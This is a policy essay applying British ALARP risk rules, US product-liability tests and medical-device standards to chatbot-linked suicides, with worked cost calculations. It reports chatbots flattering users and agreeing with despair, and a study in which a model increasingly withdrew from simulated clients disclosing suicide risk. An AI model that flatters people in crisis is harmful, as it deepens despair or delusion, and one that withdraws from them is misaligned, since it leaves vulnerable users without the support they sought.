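HSE usually deals with differences in exposure by assessing a hypothetical person. For some chemicals, this is someone in good health who works exactly forty hours a week. HSE uses a separate hypothetical person for each group that needs protection, so a chatbot regulator could use one who is in crisis for, say, three months of the year. That person's risk would be about 1 in 6,000, which is over the limit. The regulator would need evidence about how long crises last to justify choosing three months. But a company would still have to take ordinary precautions even if crises were short, just as HSE expects a factory to fit a guard to a dangerous machine however briefly anyone uses it.

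Risk per conversation is the least useful of these measures, though a company might prefer it. A risk of 1 in 200 million sounds negligible, and the company could lower it further by persuading people to chat more. If conversations doubled and deaths rose by half, the risk per conversation would fall by a quarter. That would be perverse if long hours with the chatbot were contributing to the harm.

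The annual average has a similar weakness. Barnes suggested that the average risk to workers at a nuclear plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE refused to make this a limit, because the average depends on whether the operator counts people such as contractors and staff who don't work with radiation. In the same way, a chatbot company that gained a hundred million users who only wanted help with spreadsheets would reduce its average risk without making anyone safer.

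### How engineers misuse the limits

Such mistakes are common even in industries that have used the limits for decades. Stanley and colleagues, who work for a risk consultancy, often see chemical companies confuse individual risk with the risk to a group. The limit for each person stays the same however many others are in danger, and companies need a separate limit for the group. Some companies wrongly think that if a 1 in 100,000 risk is tolerable for one person, ten people may each face only 1 in a million.

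HSE has such a limit, but it covers only accidents that kill many people at once. An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this on the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years is an average of one death per century. The hypothetical chatbot causes 1,200 deaths a year, but they happen one at a time and in different places, so this limit does not apply. HSE accepts that a low average risk can add up to an unacceptable total across a population, but it gives no number for that total, which is probably the biggest gap in its figures for chatbots.

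Another common mistake is to compare a single hazard with a limit meant for several. Stanley and colleagues argue that individual risk covers everything that could kill a person, at work and at home, so one accident scenario should use up only part of the allowance. The usual rule of thumb makes the target for a single scenario ten times stricter. HSE originally set the public limit more narrowly, for any single large plant rather than for all of a person's risks together. Even then, a company whose chatbot might contribute to deaths in several ways, such as by encouraging despair or giving bad medical advice, should not use up the whole allowance on one of them. If the target for suicide alone is 1 in 100,000, the hypothetical chatbot's risk is slightly too high even when different people are in crisis every week, since it is then 1 in 78,000.

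### Who may set the limit

Even a small deliberation can change a risk limit if somebody publishes the number and has to defend it. HSE left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks, but few people commented. By late July 1988, 24 organisations and individuals had commented on the first version (Hansard, 1988). The 1999 draft of HSE's more general document drew more than 150 responses. Still, the Hinkley Point inquiry examined the figures closely, and HSE adopted a stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations as a result.

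Other industries also treat the limit as a public matter. Hatch's *Risk acceptance criteria for railway* (2022), a consultancy's article, reports general agreement that railway criteria should come from a political process and reflect society's values. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies have to show that they meet the definition. Limits differ between countries, but every operator in a country has to follow the same rules. For example, the French limit on the probability of a reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one.

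Companies in these industries have some freedom to set their own limits. In the United States, each public transport agency sets its own safety goals and risk matrix to suit its size, according to Hatch. British chemical companies may set their own risk targets, but Stanley and colleagues say they usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's. Even so, similar sites sometimes use targets that differ by orders of magnitude, with little explanation. If this can happen under an experienced regulator, the targets of chatbot companies without one would probably differ even more.

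Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reviewed AI developers' practices in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* and found that none explicitly set a risk tolerance. They define this as a level of risk, stated as a probability and a severity, that a developer commits not to exceed. Every developer still had a tolerance in practice, because it had to decide when its safeguards were good enough to release a model, but outsiders could not tell what that tolerance was.

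Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process. Their example is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that failures likely to bring down an aircraft happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Until regulators set a tolerance for AI, they want developers to publish their own figures and consult the public about them. This would be an improvement, but a chatbot company that set its own limit would probably also choose the unit. In the hypothetical example, switching from users in crisis to average users makes the risk look almost 700 times smaller. A company that measured risk per average user could therefore announce that it had adopted HSE's public limit and never come close to exceeding it.

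### Thresholds for frontier AI

Several researchers have proposed risk limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 for basing these limits on the likelihood and impact of harm, rather than only on what a model can do. In May of that year, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable.

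In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggested thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and discrimination. They cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds, and they agree that the task can't be left to industry alone. One of their categories, toxicity, is close to the harms that families accuse chatbots of causing. As evidence of this risk, they mention a person who reportedly died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it. But a model crosses their recommended thresholds for toxicity only if it produces illegal content on request, or if its output is strongly linked to large-scale violence or human rights violations. Unless a court or regulator treated a suicide as a human rights violation, a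 chatbot could contribute to many deaths, one at a time, without crossing either threshold.

A company whose model crosses a capability threshold may have to stop developing or releasing it, and most people would want to reserve that for disasters. Regulators also can't wait to count the victims of an engineered pandemic, so they need an earlier warning sign, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon. This approach doesn't work well for suicide, because what makes a chatbot dangerous to a person in despair is its ability to hold a convincing conversation, which every popular chatbot has. Raman and colleagues themselves worry that the focus on advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities draws attention away from harms that are already happening.

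Part of the framework Campos and colleagues propose could still be useful for chatbots. They would translate a risk tolerance into pairs of measurable indicators, one of danger and one of how well the safeguards work. When the danger reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a corresponding one. A chatbot company could measure how many of its users show signs of crisis and how often the chatbot responds badly to them. To set the required levels, however, the company would have to know how many deaths result from a given number of bad responses, and nobody knows that yet.

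HSE often could not work out how likely a worker was to develop cancer or asthma from a given amount of a substance in the air, so it limited the amount instead. Under the system that HSE described in 2001, a substance with serious effects and no identifiable safe level usually had a maximum exposure limit. HSE set this at the level that employers could reasonably achieve in the type of work where control was hardest, and employers had to go lower if that was reasonably practicable. A regulator could similarly limit how often chatbots agree with hopeless statements in a standard set of test conversations. To set the limit, it would need to know how low a rate companies could reasonably achieve, but not how many deaths the limit would prevent.

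## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

A chatbot could stay within every numerical limit and still be more dangerous than it needs to be. As well as meeting such limits, British employers must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so an inspector asks what more the employer could do and what it would cost.

### The Edwards test

The usual reading of this duty comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner named Edwards, who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The National Coal Board argued that shoring up all its roads would cost too much. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant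 compared with the sacrifice. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's staff, still uses this definition.

Written as an inequality, the test lets a company omit a precaution only if:

C > D × r × N × V

C is the yearly cost of the precaution, r is how much it reduces each exposed person's yearly risk of death, N is the number of people exposed, V is the value of preventing one death, and D is the disproportion factor. Multiplying r by N gives the number of deaths the precaution prevents in a year.

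If the disproportion factor, D, were 1, the ALARP test would be an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and a company could drop any precaution that cost more than it was worth. ALARP sets D higher, so a company must sometimes take a precaution that costs more than it is worth. When calculating the cost, C, the company also has to subtract any money the precaution saves it. For a chatbot company, the savings might include the cost of lawsuits it avoids.

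HSE warns that no simple formula can determine what is ALARP, and treats the result of such a calculation as one consideration among several. This version also counts only deaths. To include self-harm or delusions, a company would need to add terms to the calculation and assign a monetary value to each harm.

### The disproportion factor and the value of a prevented death

The courts have never put a number on "gross". In its guidance on hazardous installations, HSE tells inspectors to use a D of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks that are close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region. Between the two, inspectors use their professional judgement. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document on major chemical accidents, suggests 10 as a maximum, not a minimum, and notes that it is unclear how D should rise with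 the risk. In the unacceptable region, the inequality doesn't apply, and the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

The withdrawn guidance also allowed inspectors to raise D for a site near a hospital or large numbers of children, partly because patients and children may be more vulnerable to the hazard. The same reasoning would support a higher D for a chatbot that many teenagers use.

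V reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, not the price of any particular person's life. If each of a million people would pay £2 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. HSE used a value of about £1 million in its guidance on hazardous installations, and the withdrawn document gave £1.65 million as the 2008 figure. The Department for Transport's estimate, which other British departments also use, has since risen to a little over £2 million.

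### Human review of flagged conversations

As a precaution, a chatbot company could ask trained staff to read the conversations of users who seem to be in danger. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, report that some companies may already pass signs of an imminent threat to human reviewers. They knew of no company that then connected the user directly to human help, rather than giving them a crisis line number.

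Suppose the hypothetical chatbot with 1.2 billion users, which causes 1,200 additional deaths a year, has 1.8 million users a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the company reviews one conversation for each of them, it will carry out 93.6 million reviews a year. If each review takes ten minutes and reviewers are paid £30 an hour, a review costs £5 and the programme costs £468 million a year.

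Whether the company may omit it depends on how many deaths it would prevent. With V at £2 million, the results are:

| Share of the 1,200 deaths prevented | Deaths prevented | Value | Cost ÷ value | If D is 2 | If D is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 120 | £240 million | 1.95 | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| 3 per cent | 36 | £72 million | 6.5 | May omit | Must adopt |
| 1 per cent | 12 | £24 million | 19.5 | May omit | May omit |

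An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the programme in the first row because it costs almost twice as much as its benefits are worth, but ALARP would require it.

The choice between average users and users in crisis made a large difference to the numerical limits, but it does not change the number of deaths prevented. Lowering the risk of 1.2 billion users by 1 in 10 million prevents 120 deaths, and so does lowering the risk of 93.6 million people in crisis by 1 in 780,000. The choice does affect D, however. The average user's risk is on the edge of the broadly acceptable region, where D is about 2, while the risk to a user whose crisis lasts for months may be near or above the public limit, where D is at least 10. HSE tells inspectors to consider the people at greatest risk, so 10 seems the better choice here. With D at 10, the company would have to adopt the programme even if it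 prevented only 3 per cent of the deaths.

A real programme would also have to handle false alarms, such as those triggered by a novelist's draft or a question about song lyrics. If four in every five flags were false, the cost would rise fivefold. The ratio in the first row would then be 9.75, and a company whose users in crisis faced a risk at the limit would still have to pay for the programme.

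The company could not meet its duty by choosing a cheaper precaution instead, such as an automatic message with a crisis line's number, because HSE requires every precaution that is reasonably practicable. The main difficulty is that nobody knows which row of the table is correct.

### What counts as good practice

Inspectors seldom need this arithmetic. They usually compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice, meaning standards that HSE has judged to satisfy the law, normally after discussing them with employers, unions and other interested groups. An employer who wants to use a different method must show that it works at least as well. High standards at a few companies do not count as good practice until HSE has evaluated and recognised them. With a new technology, an employer should follow any relevant good practice and then work out from first principles whether it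 can reasonably do more.

The nearest thing to recognised good practice for chatbots is probably the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, a law passed in October 2025. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. This definition may well cover general-purpose chatbots too.

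Under SB 243, a company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of the protocol. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they made and what protocols they have. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

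SB 243 specifies little about what a protocol should contain beyond the referral, and it sets no standard for how well the protocol must work. Companies send their annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish the data but has no power under the law to reject a poor protocol. The reports don't have to cover what happened to users after a referral, so a company could report a large number of referrals even if none of those users called the number they were given.

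The AI companies' own protocols do not fill the gap. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six developers as of February 2026. Most provided crisis resources, but they differed on what else the chatbot should do. OpenAI had ChatGPT respond with empathy and offer calming exercises while directing people to professional care. Google had Gemini redirect users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Anthropic used a classifier, a program that detects signs of suicide or self-harm, to display a crisis banner in Claude. Meta offered safety tools to developers who build on its models but made their use optional. Saltz and Leibowicz found no policy on the subject from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

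Referral is the only practice that most of these companies share, and the one SB 243 requires. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a chatbot that shows a crisis number and ends the conversation may not give adequate support by clinical standards. A company could therefore comply with the law, match its competitors and still provide what many clinicians consider poor care.

Two states added stricter rules for children in 2026. In September, California enacted SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), the law imposes time limits for minors and requires companies to have safety plans and to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors,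 according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). OpenAI supported the law.

New York followed in October with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans a dozen features in companion chatbots for under-18s, including flattery, encouragement of secrecy and claims to have emotions, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports. The policy analyst Justine Gluck told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined. If "flattery" includes telling a discouraged pupil that her essay has improved, the ban will prohibit some harmless conversation.

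SB 1119 comes closer to ALARP than these bans do. Companies must work out how a chatbot could harm children, document what they did to prevent that harm, and have an independent auditor check their work. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft describes a duty to take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" each risk. Like ALARP, that wording requires a company to justify its precautions but does not list them all in advance.

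### When good practice changes every few months

California passed SB 243 in October 2025 and a much stricter law 11 months later. New York's law came seven weeks after that. The chatbots changed during this period too. ALARP allows for change, since HSE expects employers to keep reviewing their precautions and accepts that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. But ALARP doesn't require standards to rise continually. A new method becomes compulsory only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and an old factory need not always meet the standard for a new one.

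The allowance for old factories would seldom help a chatbot company. Rebuilding a chemical plant is expensive, but a company can update its chatbot for every user at once. It would therefore struggle to show that keeping an older, more dangerous version was reasonable. The main costs of updating would be testing the new version and dealing with users who preferred the old one.

A more serious problem is that crisis protocols may change too quickly for good practice to reflect experience, as it is supposed to. An inspector can rely on the standard for a machine guard because many factories have used the guard for years. If companies replace their crisis protocols every few months, nobody may find out whether a protocol prevented any deaths before it is replaced, and "good practice" would then mean only what most companies currently do.

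Competition can also lower such a standard. To avoid falling behind OpenAI, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*). If regulators had defined good practice as whatever the leading companies did, Google's decision would have weakened everyone's obligations.

A regulator could avoid much of this by recognising good practice in how companies choose and check their precautions, rather than in the precautions themselves. For example, it could expect every company to test a new model on long conversations with simulated users in crisis, compare the results with the previous model's, and hold back the new model if it did worse. That expectation could stay the same for years while the models and protocols changed.

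### Precautions that cause harm

The calculation so far includes only the lives saved by human review, but review might also lead to some deaths. If users learn that strangers may read their conversations, some will stop mentioning suicide, and others will stop using the chatbot. Some of these users may have nobody else to talk to. This is a countervailing risk, a risk created by a measure meant to reduce another.

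HSE's rule that an employer must offset transferred risk applies here too. If A is the number of deaths a year that a precaution adds, a company may omit the precaution only if:

C > D × (r × N − A) × V

Suppose that human review prevents 120 deaths a year and causes 40. The net benefit is then 80 deaths prevented, worth £160 million, which raises the ratio of cost to value from 1.95 to 2.9. If the review causes 100 deaths, the ratio is 11.7, and even a company that uses a disproportion factor (D) of 10 may omit the review. If it causes more than 120, the net benefit is negative, and the company should omit the review even if it is free.

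HSE limits the rule to added risk over which the employer has some control. This makes sense for a factory, but it could let a chatbot company improve its own record by driving vulnerable users away, even if just as many of them died. A user annoyed by a precaution may move to a less careful chatbot, and the first company could say that it has no control over that chatbot.

Countervailing risk also weakens the usual argument for a high D. HSE wants employers to err on the side of safety, so when uncertainty is large, it expects them to adopt precautions that seem reasonable at first sight. But if nobody knows whether a precaution saves more people than it kills, its net benefit may be negative, and multiplying that figure by a D of ten enlarges it without making the decision safer.

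*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, a 2026 conference paper by Judd, Vaz and colleagues, gives some reason to worry about chatbots that withdraw from people in distress. In the study, 43 therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source language model. In each conversation, the client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past psychiatric hospital stay, one at a time. The therapists then judged each of the model's 829 replies against five clinical criteria.

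The model nearly always expressed empathy and told the client to seek help. It named a specific source of help, such as a crisis line, in only 41 per cent of replies and invited the client to keep talking about the problem in 14 per cent. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client mentioned past self-injury in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8 per cent, about a sixth of the chance in the first. Judd and colleagues regard this as a hazard because a person who has just confided in a chatbot may feel dismissed and be less willing to seek help again. They cite clinical research finding that asking people about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts.

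The study does not show that withdrawal hurts anyone, since the clients were fictional. It tested one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors. Every message also added a risk factor, so the model may have been responding to the length of the conversation rather than the growing signs of risk. No one knows whether safety training caused the behaviour. Still, it is what one would expect if a company trained its chatbot to be cautious and measured only whether it said anything dangerous, since a chatbot that stops talking would score perfectly on that measure.

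### The warning on antidepressants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have caused deaths with a warning meant to prevent them. In October 2004 it ordered manufacturers of antidepressants to print a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It had pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4 per cent of those on the drugs, compared with 2 per cent of those on placebo. No patient died by suicide. The FDA extended the warning to young adults in 2007.

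Doctors then prescribed fewer antidepressants to young people, including some whom the drugs might have helped. Using records from 11 US health plans, Lu and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2014) estimated that antidepressant use among adolescents fell by almost a third compared with the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a sign of suicide attempts, rose by about a fifth. They found no change in deaths by suicide. But in a 2020 study of national death records, Lu and other colleagues found that youth suicides had been falling before the warnings and rose afterwards. They estimated that the warnings might have contributed to almost 6,000 additional deaths by the end of 2010.

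Critics of the 2014 study objected that most suicide attempts do not involve psychiatric drugs, and that many poisonings with them are not suicide attempts. The estimate of 6,000 deaths depends on the assumption that suicides would have kept falling without the warnings, but a recession or some other change might have reversed the trend anyway. In the UK, Wheeler and colleagues (2008) found no rise in suicide or self-harm after the medicines regulator advised against most of the newer antidepressants for under-18s in 2003, even though prescriptions fell sharply.

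Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed the US research in *Health Affairs* and kept the 11 studies they considered best designed. They concluded that the warnings had reduced treatment for depression and been followed by more suicides, and they found no sign that doctors were monitoring young patients more closely. Lu was one of the reviewers, so this isn't a fully independent check. There is strong evidence that the warnings reduced treatment, and suggestive but disputed evidence that they increased suicides.

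The case shows why the inequality needs A, the term for added deaths. Printing a warning costs almost nothing, so without A the FDA would have had to require the warning if it prevented even one death. With A, the decision depends on whether the warning prevented more deaths than it caused, which researchers still disagree about two decades later.

A rule that makes chatbots refuse to discuss suicide would cost little to implement, but its effect would depend on where people went instead. Saltz and Leibowicz report that by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, so a regulator should not assume that users will see a therapist if a chatbot turns them away.

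### "As far as possible" and "reasonable"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was stricter than ALARP. It would have required companies to reduce the risks of high-risk AI systems "as far as possible", with no mention of cost. Legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this unworkable because a company can always add another precaution and needs to know when it may stop.

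Fraser and Bello y Villarino draw their evidence from medical devices. In 2010 the European Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", and manufacturers in Europe then had to reduce risks without considering the cost. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction should end. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document. In practice, manufacturers stopped at the "state of the art", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino think meant little more than good current industry practice.

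They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have required companies to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and to "reasonably" judge the remaining risk acceptable. A reasonable company considers how likely and severe a harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the product's usefulness. They suggested "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as a compromise, since it considers cost but gives safety more weight. The final AI Act of 2024 kept "as far as technically feasible" but omitted "reasonably" before "judged". The rule seldom matters for ordinary chatbots, because general conversation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

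*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies ALARP to AI in engineering. It defines a model's risk as the expected cost of its outputs, good and bad, across all the situations in which people use it. The researchers compared ways of checking X-ray images of welds for defects. For a sound weld, a human inspector cost £350 per image. A system in which a model checked every image and sent those that seemed to show the worst defects to a human cost about £44. For a cracked weld, the human inspector was cheaper, at £1,350 against about £3,441, because the model sometimes missed cracks.

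They then asked how much more testing the model needed. Testing is worth paying for only if the result could change the decision. They treated the risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it was worth. That amounts to a D of 1, which is less strict than HSE's test, although some of the authors work at HSE.

Their method is still useful for the human-review example. Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that the programme would prevent 120 deaths or 12, and uses a D of 5, so that each prevented death counts as £10 million. On average, the programme is worth more than it costs. But if it prevents only 12 deaths, the company spends £468 million for £120 million of benefit, a loss of £348 million. A trial that revealed the true number would give the company an even chance of avoiding that loss, so it would be worth up to £174 million a year. A company that hasn't run such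 a trial therefore can't easily say that the trial would have been too expensive.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses ALARP as part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It calls for developers to build this argument throughout a system's life, rather than only test the finished model before release. It also suggests that ALARP can help with catastrophic risks, whose severity may seem infinite. The inequality does not support this, because if V is infinite, no finite cost can be disproportionate, and the developer may never omit a precaution. Deaths among chatbot users don't raise this problem, because the calculation gives them a finite value.

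One example from Feakins and colleagues matters more for chatbots than their others. A developer trains a model on human ratings of its answers so that it will refuse to help make weapons of mass destruction, but this training also makes the model more inclined to agree with users. They say the "risk owner", the person or company responsible, may choose to accept this side effect. Under HSE's rule on transferred risk, the developer would first have to count the harm to users whose despair or delusions the model then agreed with.

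### Who prices the precautions

In each of these calculations, the company supplies most of the numbers. It knows what its reviewers earn and how often its classifier is wrong, and it holds the conversations that outsiders would need to check its estimates. A company that wanted to avoid human review could assume that each conversation takes 30 minutes to read instead of 10, and that review prevents 3 per cent of deaths instead of 10. Together, these assumptions would raise the ratio of cost to value from 1.95 to 19.5, and neither would look absurd on its own. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that commercial AI providers have an interest in resolving uncertainties in favour of lower costs.

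The standard reply is that the company bears the burden of proof. Under the Edwards test, the mine owner has to show that a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the dead miner's family does not have to disprove it. HSE expects companies to estimate risks cautiously and costs realistically, counting only what a suitable precaution requires. A company that had never measured what human review achieves would lose the argument because it could not show that the benefit was small. This gives companies a reason to collect evidence they might otherwise prefer not to have, especially while courts are still deciding who is liable for chatbot harms.

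Placing the burden of proof on a company works only if someone competent checks the proof. At a chemical site, a team of HSE inspectors examines the operator's case, discusses further precautions with the operator in person, and can require those that are reasonably practicable. The closest equivalent for chatbots is the independent audits under California's SB 1119, but these cover risks to children. An auditor checking compliance with a law also may not ask what else the company could have done.

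The burden of proof should also cover claims of countervailing risk, because a company could make them about almost any precaution it disliked. It might argue, perhaps truthfully, that human review could frighten away people who need help. It should have to support that argument with evidence, for example by introducing review for some users first and measuring how many of them stop confiding in the chatbot.

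## Weighing a chatbot's benefits against its risks

An inspector who applies ALARP assumes that the chatbot will stay on the market and considers what else the company should do to reduce its risks. Deciding whether the chatbot is worth having at all requires a separate comparison of all its benefits with the harm that remains after the precautions.

A chatbot can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A company might take every practicable precaution with a companion chatbot that still does its users more harm than good. Another might sell a chatbot that saves hundreds of lives but lacks an age check that would cost almost nothing. In the United States, courts and regulators do some of the weighing of overall benefits against harms.

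### The risk-utility test

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, gave the risk-utility test its best-known wording in 1998. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person usually has to propose the alternative, and the court then compares the two designs on price, usefulness, the likelihood and severity of injuries, and any new dangers the alternative would create. The injured person also has to show that the alternative would have prevented or reduced their injury.

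Despite its name, the risk-utility test seldom involves weighing a product's total risks against its total utility. It is closer to ALARP with a disproportion factor of 1. The Institute allowed that some designs may be so dangerous and so useless that a plaintiff need not show a safer alternative, and gave the example of an exploding novelty cigar. But most courts have refused to condemn entire categories of product, such as alcoholic drinks or guns. A bereaved family would therefore have little hope of winning by arguing that companion chatbots should not exist, and would do better to challenge a particular feature.

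### Flattery as a design defect

Flattering agreement is a good feature to pick because it is central to the allegations about despair and delusion, and because companies can build chatbots that flatter less. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users too much. The previous version was an existing alternative design.

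Suppose that flattery accounts for 300 of the 1,200 deaths a year caused by the hypothetical chatbot with 1.2 billion users. A less flattering version would prevent 200 of them, but it would also drive away some lonely users, 50 of whom would die. It would therefore prevent a net 150 deaths a year, worth £300 million at £2 million each. Training and testing the new version costs £60 million a year, and many users would lose praise they enjoy. If users would pay an average of 10p a year each to keep the praise, their loss is £120 million. The total cost is then £180 million, which is less than the benefit, so the flattering design is defective. If they would pay an average of 30p, their loss is £360 million, the total cost is £420 million, and the design is not defective.

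The verdict changes at 20p a user. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10, it would change at £2.45, if an inspector counted lost enjoyment as a cost at all. Perhaps a court shouldn't count all of it either. A man who likes hearing that he is right to despair is enjoying what endangers him, and it seems odd to count that as a benefit of the design.

Jurors don't make calculations like these. They hear about one death and one rejected design, but not from the million users who liked the compliments. To help establish causation, an expert can feed the dead user's saved messages to the less flattering version of the chatbot and compare the replies, which isn't possible with a product like a kettle. However, the user would probably have written something different after the first different reply, so the comparison becomes less reliable as the conversation continues.

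### What an ordinary consumer expects

Under the older consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer, with ordinary knowledge of such products, would expect. The injured person does not have to show that an alternative design existed. Florida's Supreme Court kept this test in a 2015 asbestos case, so the test could have mattered if Megan Garcia's lawsuit had reached a jury. In California, an injured person can win under either test. Under the risk-utility test, the person must show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

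A parent whose child uses a chatbot for homework surely does not expect it to agree that the child would be better off dead, so the consumer-expectations test gives a quick and sensible answer in such a case. The test is less useful for a delusion that grows over several months, because ordinary people have no settled idea of how a chatbot should respond to someone's theory about the universe.

Under the consumer-expectations test, publicity about a harm can also have the perverse effect of helping a company defend its design. As newspapers report more deaths, ordinary consumers learn that chatbots can harm people by flattering them, and the company could argue that the danger is no longer unexpected. Under the risk-utility test, the same publicity would make the harm more foreseeable and weaken the company's position.

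### Unreasonable risk

American regulators can also act before anyone sues. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) may set a mandatory standard if it finds the standard reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an "unreasonable risk" of injury. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but courts have read it as requiring the Commission to weigh the severity of an injury, multiplied by its likelihood, against the harm the rule would do to manufacturers and consumers. The Commission must consider how much the public needs the product and how the rule would affect the product's price, usefulness and availability. The rule's benefits must bear a reasonable relationship to its costs.

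The Commission can ban a product only if no feasible standard would adequately protect the public. This rule comes closer than the risk-utility test to deciding whether a product should exist, but if a less flattering chatbot is feasible, the Commission would have to require that before it could ban the product.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission would also need evidence that its remedy works. In 1978 a federal appeals court struck down the Commission's requirement for warning signs on swimming-pool slides. The risk of paralysis was about one in ten million, and the Commission had little evidence that the signs would reduce it. A rule requiring every chatbot to display a crisis line's number might well be struck down for the same reason. The Commission may also lack authority over chatbots, since the Consumer Product Safety Act covers "articles" and a chatbot may not be one.

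### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices have to weigh benefit against risk more explicitly. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of these devices, the manufacturer first describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards, estimates each risk, and compares it with criteria chosen in advance. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer changes the design or, failing that, adds protective measures, and relies on warnings only for the risk that is left. If the remaining risk still exceeds the criteria and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may accept it only if evidence shows that the benefits of the intended use outweigh it. The manufacturer then judges all the remaining risks together and keeps collecting data once the device is on sale.

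Benefit here means better health for the patient, or improvements in patient care or public health, but not convenience or fun. This would change the verdict on the flattering chatbot, because the 20p each user would pay for compliments would no longer count. Only the emotional support would count in the chatbot's favour, and the company would have to show that the support made people healthier.

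When the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, it considers how large the benefits are, how many patients get them and how long they last. It also considers how uncertain the evidence is, what other treatments exist, and how much risk patients would accept. In November 2025, the FDA asked its digital health advisory committee to discuss generative AI for mental health. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, and then how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription, if it made diagnoses, or if children used it. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

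None of this applies to most of the chatbots that people confide in. Software is a medical device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT for general use. Under a policy it updated in January 2026, the FDA also does not regulate low-risk "general wellness" products, such as apps for managing stress. As a result, a small company has to prove a benefit if it claims its product treats depression, but a large company does not have to if people use its general-purpose chatbot to treat their own depression.

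### What users report

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can save lives is a survey in which 30 Replika users said it had helped them avoid suicide. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. They recruited the students at random from a list of users and gave each a $20 gift card. Just under half described Replika as a friend or companion, 18 per cent described something like therapy, and 37 per cent reported no benefit.

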